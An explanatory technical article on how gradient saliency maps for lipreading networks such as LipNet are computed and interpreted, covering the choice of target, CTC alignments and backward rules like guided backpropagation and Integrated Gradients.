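# Using gradient saliency maps to show which video frames a lipreading model relies on

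## How a lipreading network works and what its saliency maps were said to show

Automatic lipreading, or visual speech recognition, turns silent video of a person speaking into text. Today's lipreading programs are neural networks that take in pixels and output letters or words. People cannot tell from a network's millions of weights which moments of the video determined a word. A saliency map is one attempt to show this. It is an array the same size as the video, in which every pixel of every frame has a score for its effect on a chosen part of the output.

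The best-known gradient saliency maps in lipreading come from LipNet, a network that researchers at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind built in 2016. In *LipNet*, Assael, Shillingford and colleagues (2016) computed the maps by working backwards from the network's output to its input, and concluded that the model "attends to phonologically important regions in the video". They meant, roughly, that high scores fell on the frames in which the mouth was making the movements that distinguish the word's sounds. Their evidence was two maps from the same speaker, one for "please" and one for "lay", which they read frame by frame alongside a phonetics textbook. Two maps are little evidence for a general claim about a model, though the claim may still be true. Judging it requires some knowledge of what the network does with a clip and what the scores measure.

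### From mouth crops to letters

LipNet's input is a three-second clip of 75 frames. Software detects the speaker's face in each frame, marks 68 landmarks on it and cuts out a rectangle around the mouth, 100 pixels wide and 50 high. The network receives only these rectangles, which at three colour values per pixel come to 1,125,000 numbers per clip.

LipNet begins with three layers of spatiotemporal convolution. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so each grid acts as a detector for one pattern across the whole image. A spatiotemporal convolution also slides through time. Each of LipNet's weight grids spans three consecutive frames, so a layer can respond to movement, such as lips parting, as well as shape. After each convolution, a function called ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a pooling step keeps only the largest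 value in each two-by-two block of the image. The layers make the image much smaller but preserve all 75 time steps. At each time step, the third layer outputs the values of 96 detectors on a grid of 3 by 6 cells.

The next two layers are bidirectional GRUs (gated recurrent units). A GRU processes a sequence one step at a time, keeping a memory of earlier steps. A bidirectional GRU does this in both directions and joins the results. The output at step 30 can therefore depend on any frame in the video, which makes it hard to tell which frame a letter came from. A final layer with a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities adding up to one, gives 28 probabilities at each step, one for each of the 26 letters, the space and a special "blank".

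That makes 75 symbols for a sentence such as "set blue by A four please", which has 25 characters counting spaces. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method that speech recognition had already used for a decade, bridges the gap. Its rule for turning symbols into text is to merge adjacent repeats and then delete the blanks. Take three time steps and the word "am", with an underscore for the blank. Five sequences collapse to it: aam, amm, \_am, a\_m and am\_. CTC defines the probability of "am" as the sum of the probabilities of those five, and training pushes that sum up. In general,

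$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{u\,\in\,\mathcal{B}^{-1}(y)}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(u_t\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the video, $y$ the text, $u$ a sequence with one symbol for each of the $T$ steps, and $\mathcal{B}$ the merge-and-delete rule. The blank also keeps double letters apart: "green" needs one between its two e's, or the rule would fuse them.

A clip's CTC alignment is the sequence of characters and blanks that the network outputs before merging and deleting. The name is slightly misleading, because training doesn't reward the network for putting a letter at the frame where the mouth makes the sound. Training uses only the sentence, not the timing of each sound, and the sum above counts aam and \_am alike. Assael and colleagues got the alignments for their maps by taking the most likely symbol at every step. For their accuracy figures, they used a more elaborate search that weighed many candidate sequences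 with the help of a language model of letter patterns. Without the language model, the error rate was about 1.2 times as high. The maps therefore concern the network's raw symbols, which are close to the scored transcripts but not identical to them.

### A very small language

All of LipNet's training sentences came from the GRID corpus, in which 34 speakers each say 1,000 sentences with the same six slots:

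| Slot | Choices |
|---|---|
| Command | bin, lay, place, set |
| Colour | blue, green, red, white |
| Preposition | at, by, in, with |
| Letter | any except W |
| Digit | zero to nine |
| Adverb | again, now, please, soon |

That gives 64,000 possible sentences. Someone who knew the grammar and guessed each slot at random would get about 19% of the words right.

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the true sentence, divided by the number of words in the true sentence. On GRID in 2016, LipNet's was 4.8% for speakers who also appeared in the training data and 11.4% for four speakers who did not. Three hearing-impaired people who lipread averaged 47.7% after an introduction to the grammar and ten minutes of annotated examples. *NAVIR* (2026) describes GRID as the standard sentence-level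 benchmark and lists a later model at 3.0%. But performance on GRID did not carry over to ordinary speech. Several of LipNet's makers later built a system for video with an open vocabulary. *Large-Scale Visual Speech Recognition* (Shillingford, Assael and colleagues, 2018) reports that its word error rate on such video was 40.9%, against 89.8% for a variant of LipNet.

GRID's small grammar also affects how the saliency maps should be interpreted. Of the four adverbs, only "please" begins with closed lips. A network could therefore produce all six letters from one closed mouth near the end of the clip, and training on GRID would do little to prevent this. LipNet may or may not do this, but a map for "please" from this corpus reflects how the network tells "please" from "again", "now" and "soon", which is easier than recognising the word in free conversation.

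Lipreaders cannot tell some sounds apart by sight alone. A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another, and a viseme is a group of phonemes that look alike on the face. *Read My Lips* (Razlighi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of /p/, /b/ and /m/, which all close the lips, so "pat", "bat" and "mat" are hard to tell apart by eye. Counts of English visemes vary. *Diffusion Large Language Models for Visual Speech Recognition* (Yeo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at 10 to 13 for about 40 phonemes. *The Lipreading Gap* (Jain and Harte, 2026) uses 22 classes and *LipNet* used 13, each including one for silence.

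When Assael and colleagues trained a version of LipNet to output phonemes instead of letters, almost all its mistakes were substitutions within the same viseme, such as /p/ for /b/ or /t/ for /d/. This is decent evidence that the network had learned information about mouth shapes. It also means that when LipNet correctly writes "p" rather than "b", it cannot be relying on the closed lips alone and must also be using neighbouring sounds or the grammar.

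### The gradient as a map

The image saliency map goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who worked on photographs. They had a network that sorted images into 1,000 classes, and they wanted to rank the pixels of a given image by their influence on the score of a given class. If that score were just a weighted sum of pixel values, the weights would answer the question: a pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, matters a lot. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum over the whole range of possible images. Very close to one particular image $x_0$, though, it behaves approximately like one:

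$$S(x)\approx w^{\top}x+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

Here $S$ is the target, the single output number under study, and $w$ is the input gradient, the derivative of $S$ with respect to each number in the input. Backpropagation computes all of these derivatives in one pass, starting at the output and applying the chain rule layer by layer. Training uses the same algorithm to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the pixels.

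To get one score per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest of the three colour values. Carried over to video, with $t$ for the frame, $i$ and $j$ for the position in it and $c$ for the colour channel, that is

$$M_{t,i,j}=\max_{c}\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{t,c,i,j}}\right|,$$

or 375,000 scores for a LipNet clip. LipNet's own maps differ in one respect, since Assael and colleagues used guided backpropagation, a variant that also throws away negative signals on the way back.

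Simonyan and colleagues describe high-scoring pixels as those that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". They expected such pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, with a network that had not been trained on any boxes. The winning system, which was trained on the task, had an error rate of 29.9%. The result suggests that large gradients do tend to fall on the right object, although a separate colour-matching step had to fill in the parts that the maps missed.

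This is weaker support for saliency maps in lipreading than one might hope. A map for a photograph of a dog on a lawn can be wrong by highlighting the grass, but LipNet's crops show a mouth in every frame, so highlighting the mouth is not evidence that a map is right. The interesting claim is about *when* the scores are high, which the contest did not test.

### Three senses of "attends"

In current machine learning, attention has a technical meaning. Many networks contain layers that compute a weight for each pair of positions in a sequence, and the weight sets how much of one position's content flows into the other. One can inspect these attention weights directly. LipNet has no such layers, only convolutions, GRUs and a linear layer, so its makers were using the word "attention" loosely. Even in networks that have attention weights, a large weight shows only that content flowed from one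 position to another, and later layers may make little use of that content.

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes by a very small amount. Most readers will take "attends to these frames" to mean something closer to reliance, which is how much the output changes when part of the input is removed or replaced. Either can be high while the other is low. Suppose the lips are so plainly shut in some frame that the network gives "p" a probability of 0.999. A slight change to the frame will barely change that probability, so the gradient is tiny. (The slope of a softmax probability $p$ against its own score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999.) But if an open mouth replaces the shut lips, the network may no longer predict "p". Conversely, the output can be very sensitive to small changes in a frame but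 hardly change when the frame is removed, because the frames on either side, a twenty-fifth of a second away, show almost the same thing.

Measuring reliance requires changing the input. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered up parts of a photograph to find which ones a classifier needed. Confusingly, they called this a "sensitivity analysis". Razlighi and colleagues do something similar for a whole clip of speech. They take the log-probability that a lipreading model gives a sentence with the real video, and subtract the log-probability it gives the same sentence when the video is just the first mouth frame repeated. If the lips are invisible, the difference is near zero.

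Assael and colleagues cite Zeiler and Fergus as well as Simonyan and colleagues for their visualisations, but they used a backward pass and did not cover or delete any frames. Their maps are therefore evidence about a modified form of sensitivity, and inferring reliance from them still needs justification.

### Lipreading models since LipNet

LipNet computes its 75 sets of probabilities from the video alone, and the symbol at one step does not affect the symbol at the next. Most of its successors write text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), basing each token on the video and the tokens before it. Auto-AVSR does this with an attention-based decoder trained on 3,448 hours of video, and also has a CTC output. AV-HuBERT first learns to predict hidden stretches of 1,759 hours of talking-face video without transcripts, then trains on 433 hours with transcripts. Llama-AVSR passes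 AV-HuBERT's visual features to a large language model, which writes the sentence. Yeo and colleagues' model first fills in the words it is most confident of, instead of working from left to right, and uses them as context for the rest.

A lipreading model that generates text token by token does not output one symbol per frame, which changes the outputs that can be differentiated to make a saliency map. The probability of a word may also depend more on the preceding words than on anything on the speaker's face.

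The standard test is now LRS3, a set of clips from TED and TEDx talks. Yeo and colleagues compare models' word error rates on it from video alone. The lowest is 12.8%, for a 2024 system trained on 100,000 hours of transcribed video, and their own model gets 19.4%. Their result is a record only among models whose transcribed training data come from LRS3 alone, although Uko (2026), in *AI lip-reading tech cuts ambiguity and misinterpretation*, reported it as a new record. *Pay Attention to CTC* (2026) gives 17.6% for the best version of USR 2.0, a single model that accepts video, audio or both.

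Away from talks and broadcasts the picture is much worse, and the comparison with LipNet's old corpus is an odd one. Jain and Harte (2026), in *AVSRBench*, ran three current models on GRID, which none of them had seen in training:

| Model, video only | Word error rate on LRS3 | Word error rate on GRID |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-AVSR | 19.1% | 66.5% |
| AV-HuBERT | 28.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama-AVSR | 26.2% | 116.4% |

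An error rate above 100% is possible because the model can add words that nobody said. AV-HuBERT turned "place blue in b 7 please" into "but it's blue and pizzaval bees". LipNet's 4.8% came after training on GRID itself, so the table doesn't show that LipNet is the better lipreader. It does suggest that much of the skill on either corpus is knowing what people there tend to say.

In *The Lipreading Gap*, the same two researchers tried to measure that directly, using 2,189 isolated words. Across four models, errors correlated more strongly with how rarely a word occurs in the LRS3 training text (0.35 on average) than with how hard it is for people to lipread (0.22). They conclude that the models rely primarily on language cues. "Primarily" seems too strong, because both correlations are modest and a model could be using visual details that people miss. But it seems clear that language cues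 contribute substantially.

Many current systems also take in sound. In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) tested how much six of them depend on each source by deleting all the audio or all the video at inference. With clean sound, deleting the video barely raised the error rate, while deleting the audio raised it tenfold to a hundredfold for most of the models. A saliency map computed over such a model's video frames with the sound on would still rank the frames, even though the transcript would be nearly the same without any of them.

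## Choosing what to differentiate: a sentence, a word or a single output step

LipNet outputs 2,100 probabilities for a three-second clip, but backpropagation has to start from a single number, the target. Anyone making a saliency map must first choose or construct that target, and the map shows only what affects it. If the target adds up the evidence for six words, the map combines the evidence for all six, even if the figure shows only the frames of one word.

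### LipNet's target

Assael and colleagues added up the probabilities of the symbols in the clip's CTC alignment:

$$S(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(\hat u_t),\qquad \hat u_t=\arg\max_k\,p_t(k).$$

$p_t(k)$ is the probability the network assigns to symbol $k$ at step $t$, and $\hat u$ is the alignment. They then computed the gradient of $S$ with respect to every pixel, keeping $\hat u$ fixed. Fixing $\hat u$ doesn't affect the gradient, because a tiny change to the video leaves the most likely symbols unchanged unless there is a tie.

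As written, the sum covers every step of the clip, and blanks count as much as letters. If each character of "set blue by A four please", including spaces, occupies one step, 50 of the 75 terms are probabilities of blanks and only six are probabilities of the letters in "please". Any frame can affect any step, so a frame shown under "please" may be bright because it affects the "r" of "four" or a blank.

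The maps may have been more specific than this. Assael and colleagues do not say whether they limited the sum, or the clip, to the word in question, so anyone reproducing the maps has to guess. They did have single-word clips, which they had cut as extra training examples using the word start and end times supplied with GRID. If they used one of these, the map for "please" shows which frames mattered for that word, though on its own rather than in a sentence.

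Adding up the probabilities before differentiating also lets effects cancel. If brightening a pixel raises the probability of "p" at one step and lowers the probability of a blank at the next by the same amount, the pixel's gradient is zero, even though the pixel affects both probabilities.

### One word or one letter

The simplest way to make the map specific is to sum over one word's steps:

$$S_w(x)=\sum_{t\in T_w}p_t(\hat u_t),$$

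where $T_w$ contains the steps at which the alignment has the letters of word $w$. The gradient still reaches all 75 frames, which is useful. If a frame from "four" is bright in a map made this way for "please", the network's output for "please" is sensitive to the neighbouring word. A map for the whole sentence can't show that.

One can also differentiate the output for a single letter at a single step. Markert, Parracone and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition*, did this for DeepSpeech, an audio model that assigns a letter to each short slice of sound using that slice and the nine on either side. This gave them a separate map for each letter. They then took absolute values, so that opposite effects could not cancel, and added up the scores in two ways: over all the slices that affect one letter, and over all the letters that one slice affects. Differentiating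 LipNet's target can show only how much a frame affects the outputs overall, as the second sum does. Producing the equivalent maps for LipNet would take 75 backward passes instead of one.

### Confident steps almost disappear

Suppose that only two symbols are plausible at some step, "p" and "b". The probability $p$ of the letter "p" then depends only on the margin $m=z_{\mathrm p}-z_{\mathrm b}$, the difference between the two raw scores, or logits, that go into the softmax, and

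$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial x},\qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x}=(1-p)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial x}.$$

Now take two steps, one where the network gives its chosen symbol a probability of 0.999 and one where it gives 0.6. Suppose the video affects both margins equally. The steps still get very different weights in the map:

| Target | Factor at 0.999 | Factor at 0.6 | Ratio |
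|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.001 | 0.24 | 240 |
| Log-probability | 0.001 | 0.4 | 400 |
| Margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So LipNet's sum gives the uncertain step 240 times the weight of the confident one. This weighting helps show which frames could most easily change the output, but not what made the network assign such a high probability to "p". Taking logarithms makes the imbalance worse here, though it helps when the network gives a symbol a low probability. At a probability of 0.01, the factor is 0.99 instead of about 0.01.

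For a single output step, the saliency maps for $p$ and $\log p$ differ only in brightness, because the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) gives an example using Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser heatmap from gradients at a late layer. The heatmaps from probabilities and log-probabilities were hard to tell apart, probably for the same reason. The choice between $p$ and $\log p$ matters when a target combines several steps.

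Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Read Speech Beyond the Lips?*, trained LipNet's architecture on face crops from GRID and also made maps with guided backpropagation. But they multiplied the probabilities along the greedy alignment instead of adding them. The gradient of a product is

$$\nabla_x\prod_t p_t(\hat u_t)=\Big(\prod_t p_t(\hat u_t)\Big)\sum_t\nabla_x\log p_t(\hat u_t),$$

so apart from overall brightness, theirs is a map of the summed log-probabilities. Compared with LipNet's sum, it gives more weight to steps where even the best guess has a low probability. A step whose top symbol has probability 0.3 counts for about three times as much, relative to a confident step, as it would in LipNet's map. The two sets of maps are therefore not directly comparable, although the architecture and the backward rule are the same.

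### Spikes and blanks

Networks trained with CTC tend to output each symbol in a brief spike, with blanks in between. Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension*, call such alignments "peaky". Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, compared the word timings of five CTC audio models with reference timings for spontaneous speech. The models' words were 60 to 136 milliseconds too short on average, or about one and a half to three and a half frames of GRID video. LipNet is also trained with CTC, but its spikes could be wider or narrower.

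For a vowel that lasts eight frames, the network may output letters in one or two steps and blanks in the rest. If those blanks have probabilities close to 1, they add almost nothing to the gradient. A dim stretch of the saliency map in the middle of the vowel might then mean only that the target had no letter there. Most of the gradient will come from the edges of the spikes, where a letter and a blank have similar probabilities. The uncertainty at those steps may be only about when to output the letter, not which letter to output.

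This can be misleading. Suppose the network gives "p" a probability of 0.99 at one step, then gives 0.4 to another "p" and 0.6 to a blank at the next. Both continuations collapse to the same text, so the second step makes very little difference to the output. Yet in LipNet's sum, the second step has about 24 times the weight of the first (0.24 against 0.0099).

The CTC likelihood of the transcript, $p(y\mid x)$, avoids this by adding up all the alignments that give the same text. In the example it is $1-0.01\times0.6=0.994$, and the step with the uncertain blank now has less than half the weight of the confident one (0.0024 against 0.0059). In general, let $\gamma_t(k\mid y)$ be the probability that step $t$ has symbol $k$, given that the final text is $y$. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) gives the standard result that $\gamma$ is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect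 to the log-probabilities. Carrying that through the softmax gives

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_t\sum_k\big(\gamma_t(k\mid y)-p_t(k)\big)\,\nabla_x z_t(k).$$

An output step contributes more to the gradient when knowing the text would change the prediction there more. When the network assigns its transcript a probability close to 1, $\gamma$ and $p$ are almost equal everywhere and the whole gradient shrinks. Differentiating the likelihood therefore reduces the influence of irrelevant timing but leaves the problem of saturation unsolved.

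### Why raw scores are risky

Differentiating the logit $z_t(\hat u_t)$ avoids the shrinking factors. Simonyan and colleagues also used logits for their photographs, because a class's probability can rise when only the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted to concentrate on the class itself.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised a serious problem with this. Take any function $g(x)$ of the input and add it to all the logits. The softmax divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials, so the extra factor cancels:

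$$\frac{e^{z_k+g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+g}}=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ of the input video to every logit leaves all probabilities and transcripts unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla_x g$. If $g$ were a large multiple of the brightness of one corner of frame 60, every letter's logit map would show high saliency in that corner, even though the network would behave as before.

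Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built a network like this by adding ten times the total activity in the top-left cell of a late layer to all the logits of a standard photo classifier. In their examples, the logit heatmaps moved to the top-left corner, but the probability heatmaps did not change. Further training would not remove the addition, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

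Training does not determine $g$, so it may not be small even if, as is likely, nobody has sabotaged the lipreading network in this way. Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that logit gradients usually look sensible, and hypothesized that logits also contain an implicit model of what typical examples of each class look like. They tested this on small photographs and found that training a network to improve the implicit model made its gradients better at identifying unimportant pixels. If they are right, a logit map for "p" may partly show what makes a clip look like typical footage of a "p", which need not be what made the network prefer "p" to "b".

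A margin avoids this problem because $g$ cancels: $(z_a+g)-(z_b+g)=z_a-z_b$. It also equals $\log(p_a/p_b)$, so it depends only on the network's predictions. But Srinivas and Fleuret also show that a tiny, very rapid ripple in the loss can change its gradient a lot while barely changing its value, and a margin has the same weakness.

### "Please" rather than "again"

A margin requires a choice of rival. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as moving from "Why P?" to "Why P, rather than Q?". Adding the rival can change the map a lot. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), a standard relevance method produced the same map for "zebra" and "elephant" on a photograph containing both, while the contrastive versions picked out the right animal. Similarly, maps for "please" and "again" from the same clip might both be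 bright wherever the mouth moves quickly, so it is worth computing both before drawing strong conclusions from either.

Probabilities are already contrastive to some extent. With more than two symbols,

$$\nabla_x p_c=p_c\sum_{k\neq c}p_k\,(\nabla_x z_c-\nabla_x z_k),$$

which is a sum of margins, each weighted by the probability of the rival. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for Grad-CAM heatmaps. At the edge of a CTC spike, however, the most probable rival is usually the blank. A map of the probability of "p" would then mostly be about "p" rather than nothing yet, when a phonetic reading of the map needs "p" rather than some other letter.

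For whole words, one can compare the transcript $y$ with a version $y'$ that has "again" in place of "please":

$$M(x)=\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y'\mid x),$$

$$\nabla_x M=\sum_t\sum_k\big(\gamma_t(k\mid y)-\gamma_t(k\mid y')\big)\,\nabla_x z_t(k).$$

Steps where both sentences need the same symbol contribute nothing to the gradient, so there is no need to isolate the word by hand. The gradient also doesn't vanish just because the network is confident. However, if the network gives $y'$ a very low probability, it may align the letters of "again" with implausible places in the clip. GRID has only three alternatives to "please", so it's easy to try them all.

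Experiments on photographs don't settle which target is best, because the result depends on how the maps are judged. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods gave noticeably different results for logits and probabilities, and that logits were better at locating the relevant region. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) points out that maps made from a class's probability unsurprisingly do best when researchers judge maps by their effect on that probability.

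### Models that write token by token

For most current lipreading models, the natural target is the log-probability of one token, given the video and the text before it:

$$S_s(x)=\log p(a_s\mid a_1,\dots,a_{s-1},x).$$

Differentiating each token's log-probability takes one backward pass per token and gives a table with a row for each token and a column for each frame. Cappellazzo and colleagues explain the same log-probability with Shapley values, which they compute by masking inputs, rather than with gradients. CTC models can produce such a table too. The probability of the third letter of "please", given the letters before it, is the total probability of all outputs that begin with the transcript up to "ple", divided by the total for outputs that begin with the transcript up to "pl".

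Zeyer and colleagues made these tables for sixteen audio models and used them to estimate when each word began and ended. For OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, the boundaries were off by 53 milliseconds on average, compared with 49 for timings from the model's attention weights. For a streaming CTC model, which outputs its symbols late, the error was 158 milliseconds, compared with 366 for the model's own timings. These results suggest that a token's gradients tend to fall near the sound of the word. But the search for boundaries assumed that the words came in order, and it gave less weight to quiet moments because the gradients were active even in silence. Without this loudness weighting, which can't be used on silent video, Whisper's error rose to 70 milliseconds. The tables are also slow to compute, since Whisper's backward passes took more than ten times as long as the forward pass.

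Each row shows the video's influence on one token given the text before it, so the rows for a single word can differ greatly. In GRID's last slot, a "p" can only lead to "please". A model that has learned the grammar and writes one letter at a time will be almost certain of the other five letters whatever the video shows, so their rows will be nearly empty and most of the visual evidence will appear in the row for "p". Adding the log-probabilities of all the word's tokens gives the log-probability of the whole word, which is a better target for questions about the word. This target still leaves out the video's indirect effect through earlier words. If a frame helped the model write "four", and "four" then made "please" more likely, the map for "please" does not count that effect, because the calculation holds the earlier text fixed.

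### Which target to use

| Question | Target |
|---|---|
| Which frames is the whole transcript sensitive to? | CTC log-likelihood, or the summed log-probabilities of all tokens |
| Which frames is one word sensitive to? | Log-probability of the word, given the text before it |
| Why this word and not another? | Difference between the log-likelihoods of two transcripts |
| Why this letter at this step? | Margin over a chosen letter |
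| Why did the letter appear now? | Margin over the blank |
| Which frames go with which token? | Table of token log-probabilities by frame |

The claim that LipNet attends to phonologically important frames is mainly about what distinguishes one word from another, so the best quantity to differentiate is the log-likelihood of the transcript with "please" minus that of the same transcript with "again", "now" or "soon". LipNet's sum is quick to compute and reasonable for a first look at a clip, but its gradient also depends on the other words, the blanks and the timing of the letters. Anyone publishing a map should state the formula, the steps it covers and the competing word, if any, because readers can't work these out from the picture alone.

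## Choosing the backward rule: plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients

After choosing a target, one has to choose a rule for propagating it back to the pixels. The obvious rule is to compute the true derivatives, as Simonyan and colleagues did, but the resulting maps are often noisy. Other rules give cleaner maps, and Assael and colleagues used one of the cleanest, guided backpropagation, for LipNet. But guided backpropagation seems to produce clean lines mainly by reproducing the input, and a map that reproduces the video will show a mouth regardless of what the network has learned.

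### Three rules that differ only at the ReLUs

The plain gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation treat every layer alike except ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Let $y$ be the number that enters a ReLU on the forward pass, and $R$ the signal that reaches it from above on the backward pass. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, define the three rules by the signal $T$ that each passes down:

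$$T_{\text{plain}}=\mathbf 1[y>0]\,R,\qquad T_{\text{deconv}}=\max(R,0),\qquad T_{\text{guided}}=\mathbf 1[y>0]\,\max(R,0),$$

where $\mathbf 1[y>0]$ is 1 if $y$ is positive and 0 otherwise. There are four cases:

| $y$ | $R$ | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

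Plain gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation each take one backward pass, but they treat ReLUs differently. The plain gradient passes nothing through a ReLU that was off, because a tiny change to its input would leave its output at zero. Deconvolution (Zeiler and Fergus) ignores whether the ReLU was on and discards negative signals instead. Guided backpropagation (Springenberg et al., 2014) passes a signal only if the ReLU was on and the signal is positive.

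A pixel can raise the output by strengthening a feature that counts in favour of it or by weakening a feature that counts against it. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that guided backpropagation discards negative signals to keep only the first kind of influence, so the map shows evidence that features are present but not evidence that they are absent. This makes the map clearer, but it is awkward for lipreading because part of what identifies a "p" may be an absence, such as the lack of any gap between the lips.

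### Four methods that use the true gradient

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the input's value, $x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$, and needs no extra backward pass. These products equal each input's contribution to the total for a weighted sum, but only approximate it for a deep network.

Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline input $x'$, a reference clip that stands for "no information". It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real clip:

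$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, according to Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Each point needs its own backward pass. Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the scores of all the inputs add up to $S(x)-S(x')$. If the computed total is far from this difference, the sum used too few points.

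SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $N$ copies of the input with random noise $g_n$ added:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_x S(x+g_n).$$

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the usual settings as 50 noisy copies of the input, with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. The average of their gradients estimates the gradient of a slightly blurred version of the target, although Sarpong and Commey point out that this stops being true if one takes absolute values before averaging. In video, fresh noise in every frame makes the clip flicker, and LipNet's filters can respond to flicker as they would to movement. Adding the same noise pattern to all 75 frames would avoid the flicker.

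Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolution layer. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the output of detector $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and there are $Z$ positions, the map is

$$L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_kA^k_{ij}\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .$$

Grad-CAM takes less than one full backward pass. On LipNet's pooled features, the map would have 3 by 6 cells at each time step, which is too coarse to trace the lips but fine enough to show *when* the scores are high. Adapting Grad-CAM to video requires deciding whether each detector's weight, $\alpha_k$, should be an average over one time step or over all 75. A single average gives each detector the same weight throughout the clip, so the timing in the map depends only on when the detectors are active, not on when the target depends on them.

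### Two examples small enough to work by hand

The network $f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{relu}(x_1)-\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$ has two inputs. At the point $(1,1)$, both ReLUs are on, and the backward signals that reach them are 1 and −1. The plain gradient is therefore $(1,-1)$, which means that raising $x_1$ raises the output and raising $x_2$ lowers it by the same amount. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal and gives $(1,0)$, so the second input is missing from the map even though it matters as much as the first.

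Guided backpropagation can also give a nonzero score to an input that has no effect on the output. The function $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x)$ is zero for every $x$, so its gradient is zero too. Guided backpropagation drops the negative gradient from the second term and gives a positive $x$ a score of 1. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different guided maps, which can't happen with plain gradients.

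The plain gradient fails on a different example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{relu}(1-x)$ at $x=2$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The slope at $x=2$ is zero, so the plain gradient gives the input no credit, even though increasing $x$ from 0 raised the output to its maximum. This is the same saturation problem, but inside the network instead of at the softmax. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, because the slope averages ½ along the path (1 on the first half, 0 on the second) and is multiplied by the distance of 2. But the score depends on the baseline, and a baseline of 1.5 would give a score of 0.

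Guided backpropagation also gives 0 at $x=2$. It gives 0 even at $x=0.5$, where the true gradient is 1, because the input raises the output by suppressing a ReLU that lowers it. If a network recognised closed lips because its open-mouth detectors were inactive, a guided map would leave out this evidence from absence.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the input

Nie and colleagues start with a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolution layer with $N$ random filters $w_i$, then a ReLU, then a single output with a random weight $V_i$ for each filter at each position. The contribution of one small image patch $y$ to the saliency map is

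$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(V_i)\,w_i\,\mathbf 1[w_i^{\top}y>0],$$

where $h(V)$ is $V$ for the plain gradient and $\max(V,0)$ for guided backpropagation.

The condition in brackets keeps only the filters that overlap positively with the patch. Random filters point in every direction, but the ones that pass this condition all lean towards $y$. On average their sideways parts cancel, and what remains points along $y$ itself:

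$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1[w^{\top}y>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert},$$

with $c$ the standard deviation of the weights. In other words, the average of the active filters is a picture of the patch.

The plain gradient multiplies each active filter by its output weight and adds up the results. The weights are negative as often as positive, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters with positive output weights, so they add up to the input patch instead of cancelling. This happens all over the image, and the overlapping patches join into a copy of the input. Choosing another output changes little, because it only selects another random half of the filters, whose average is much the same.

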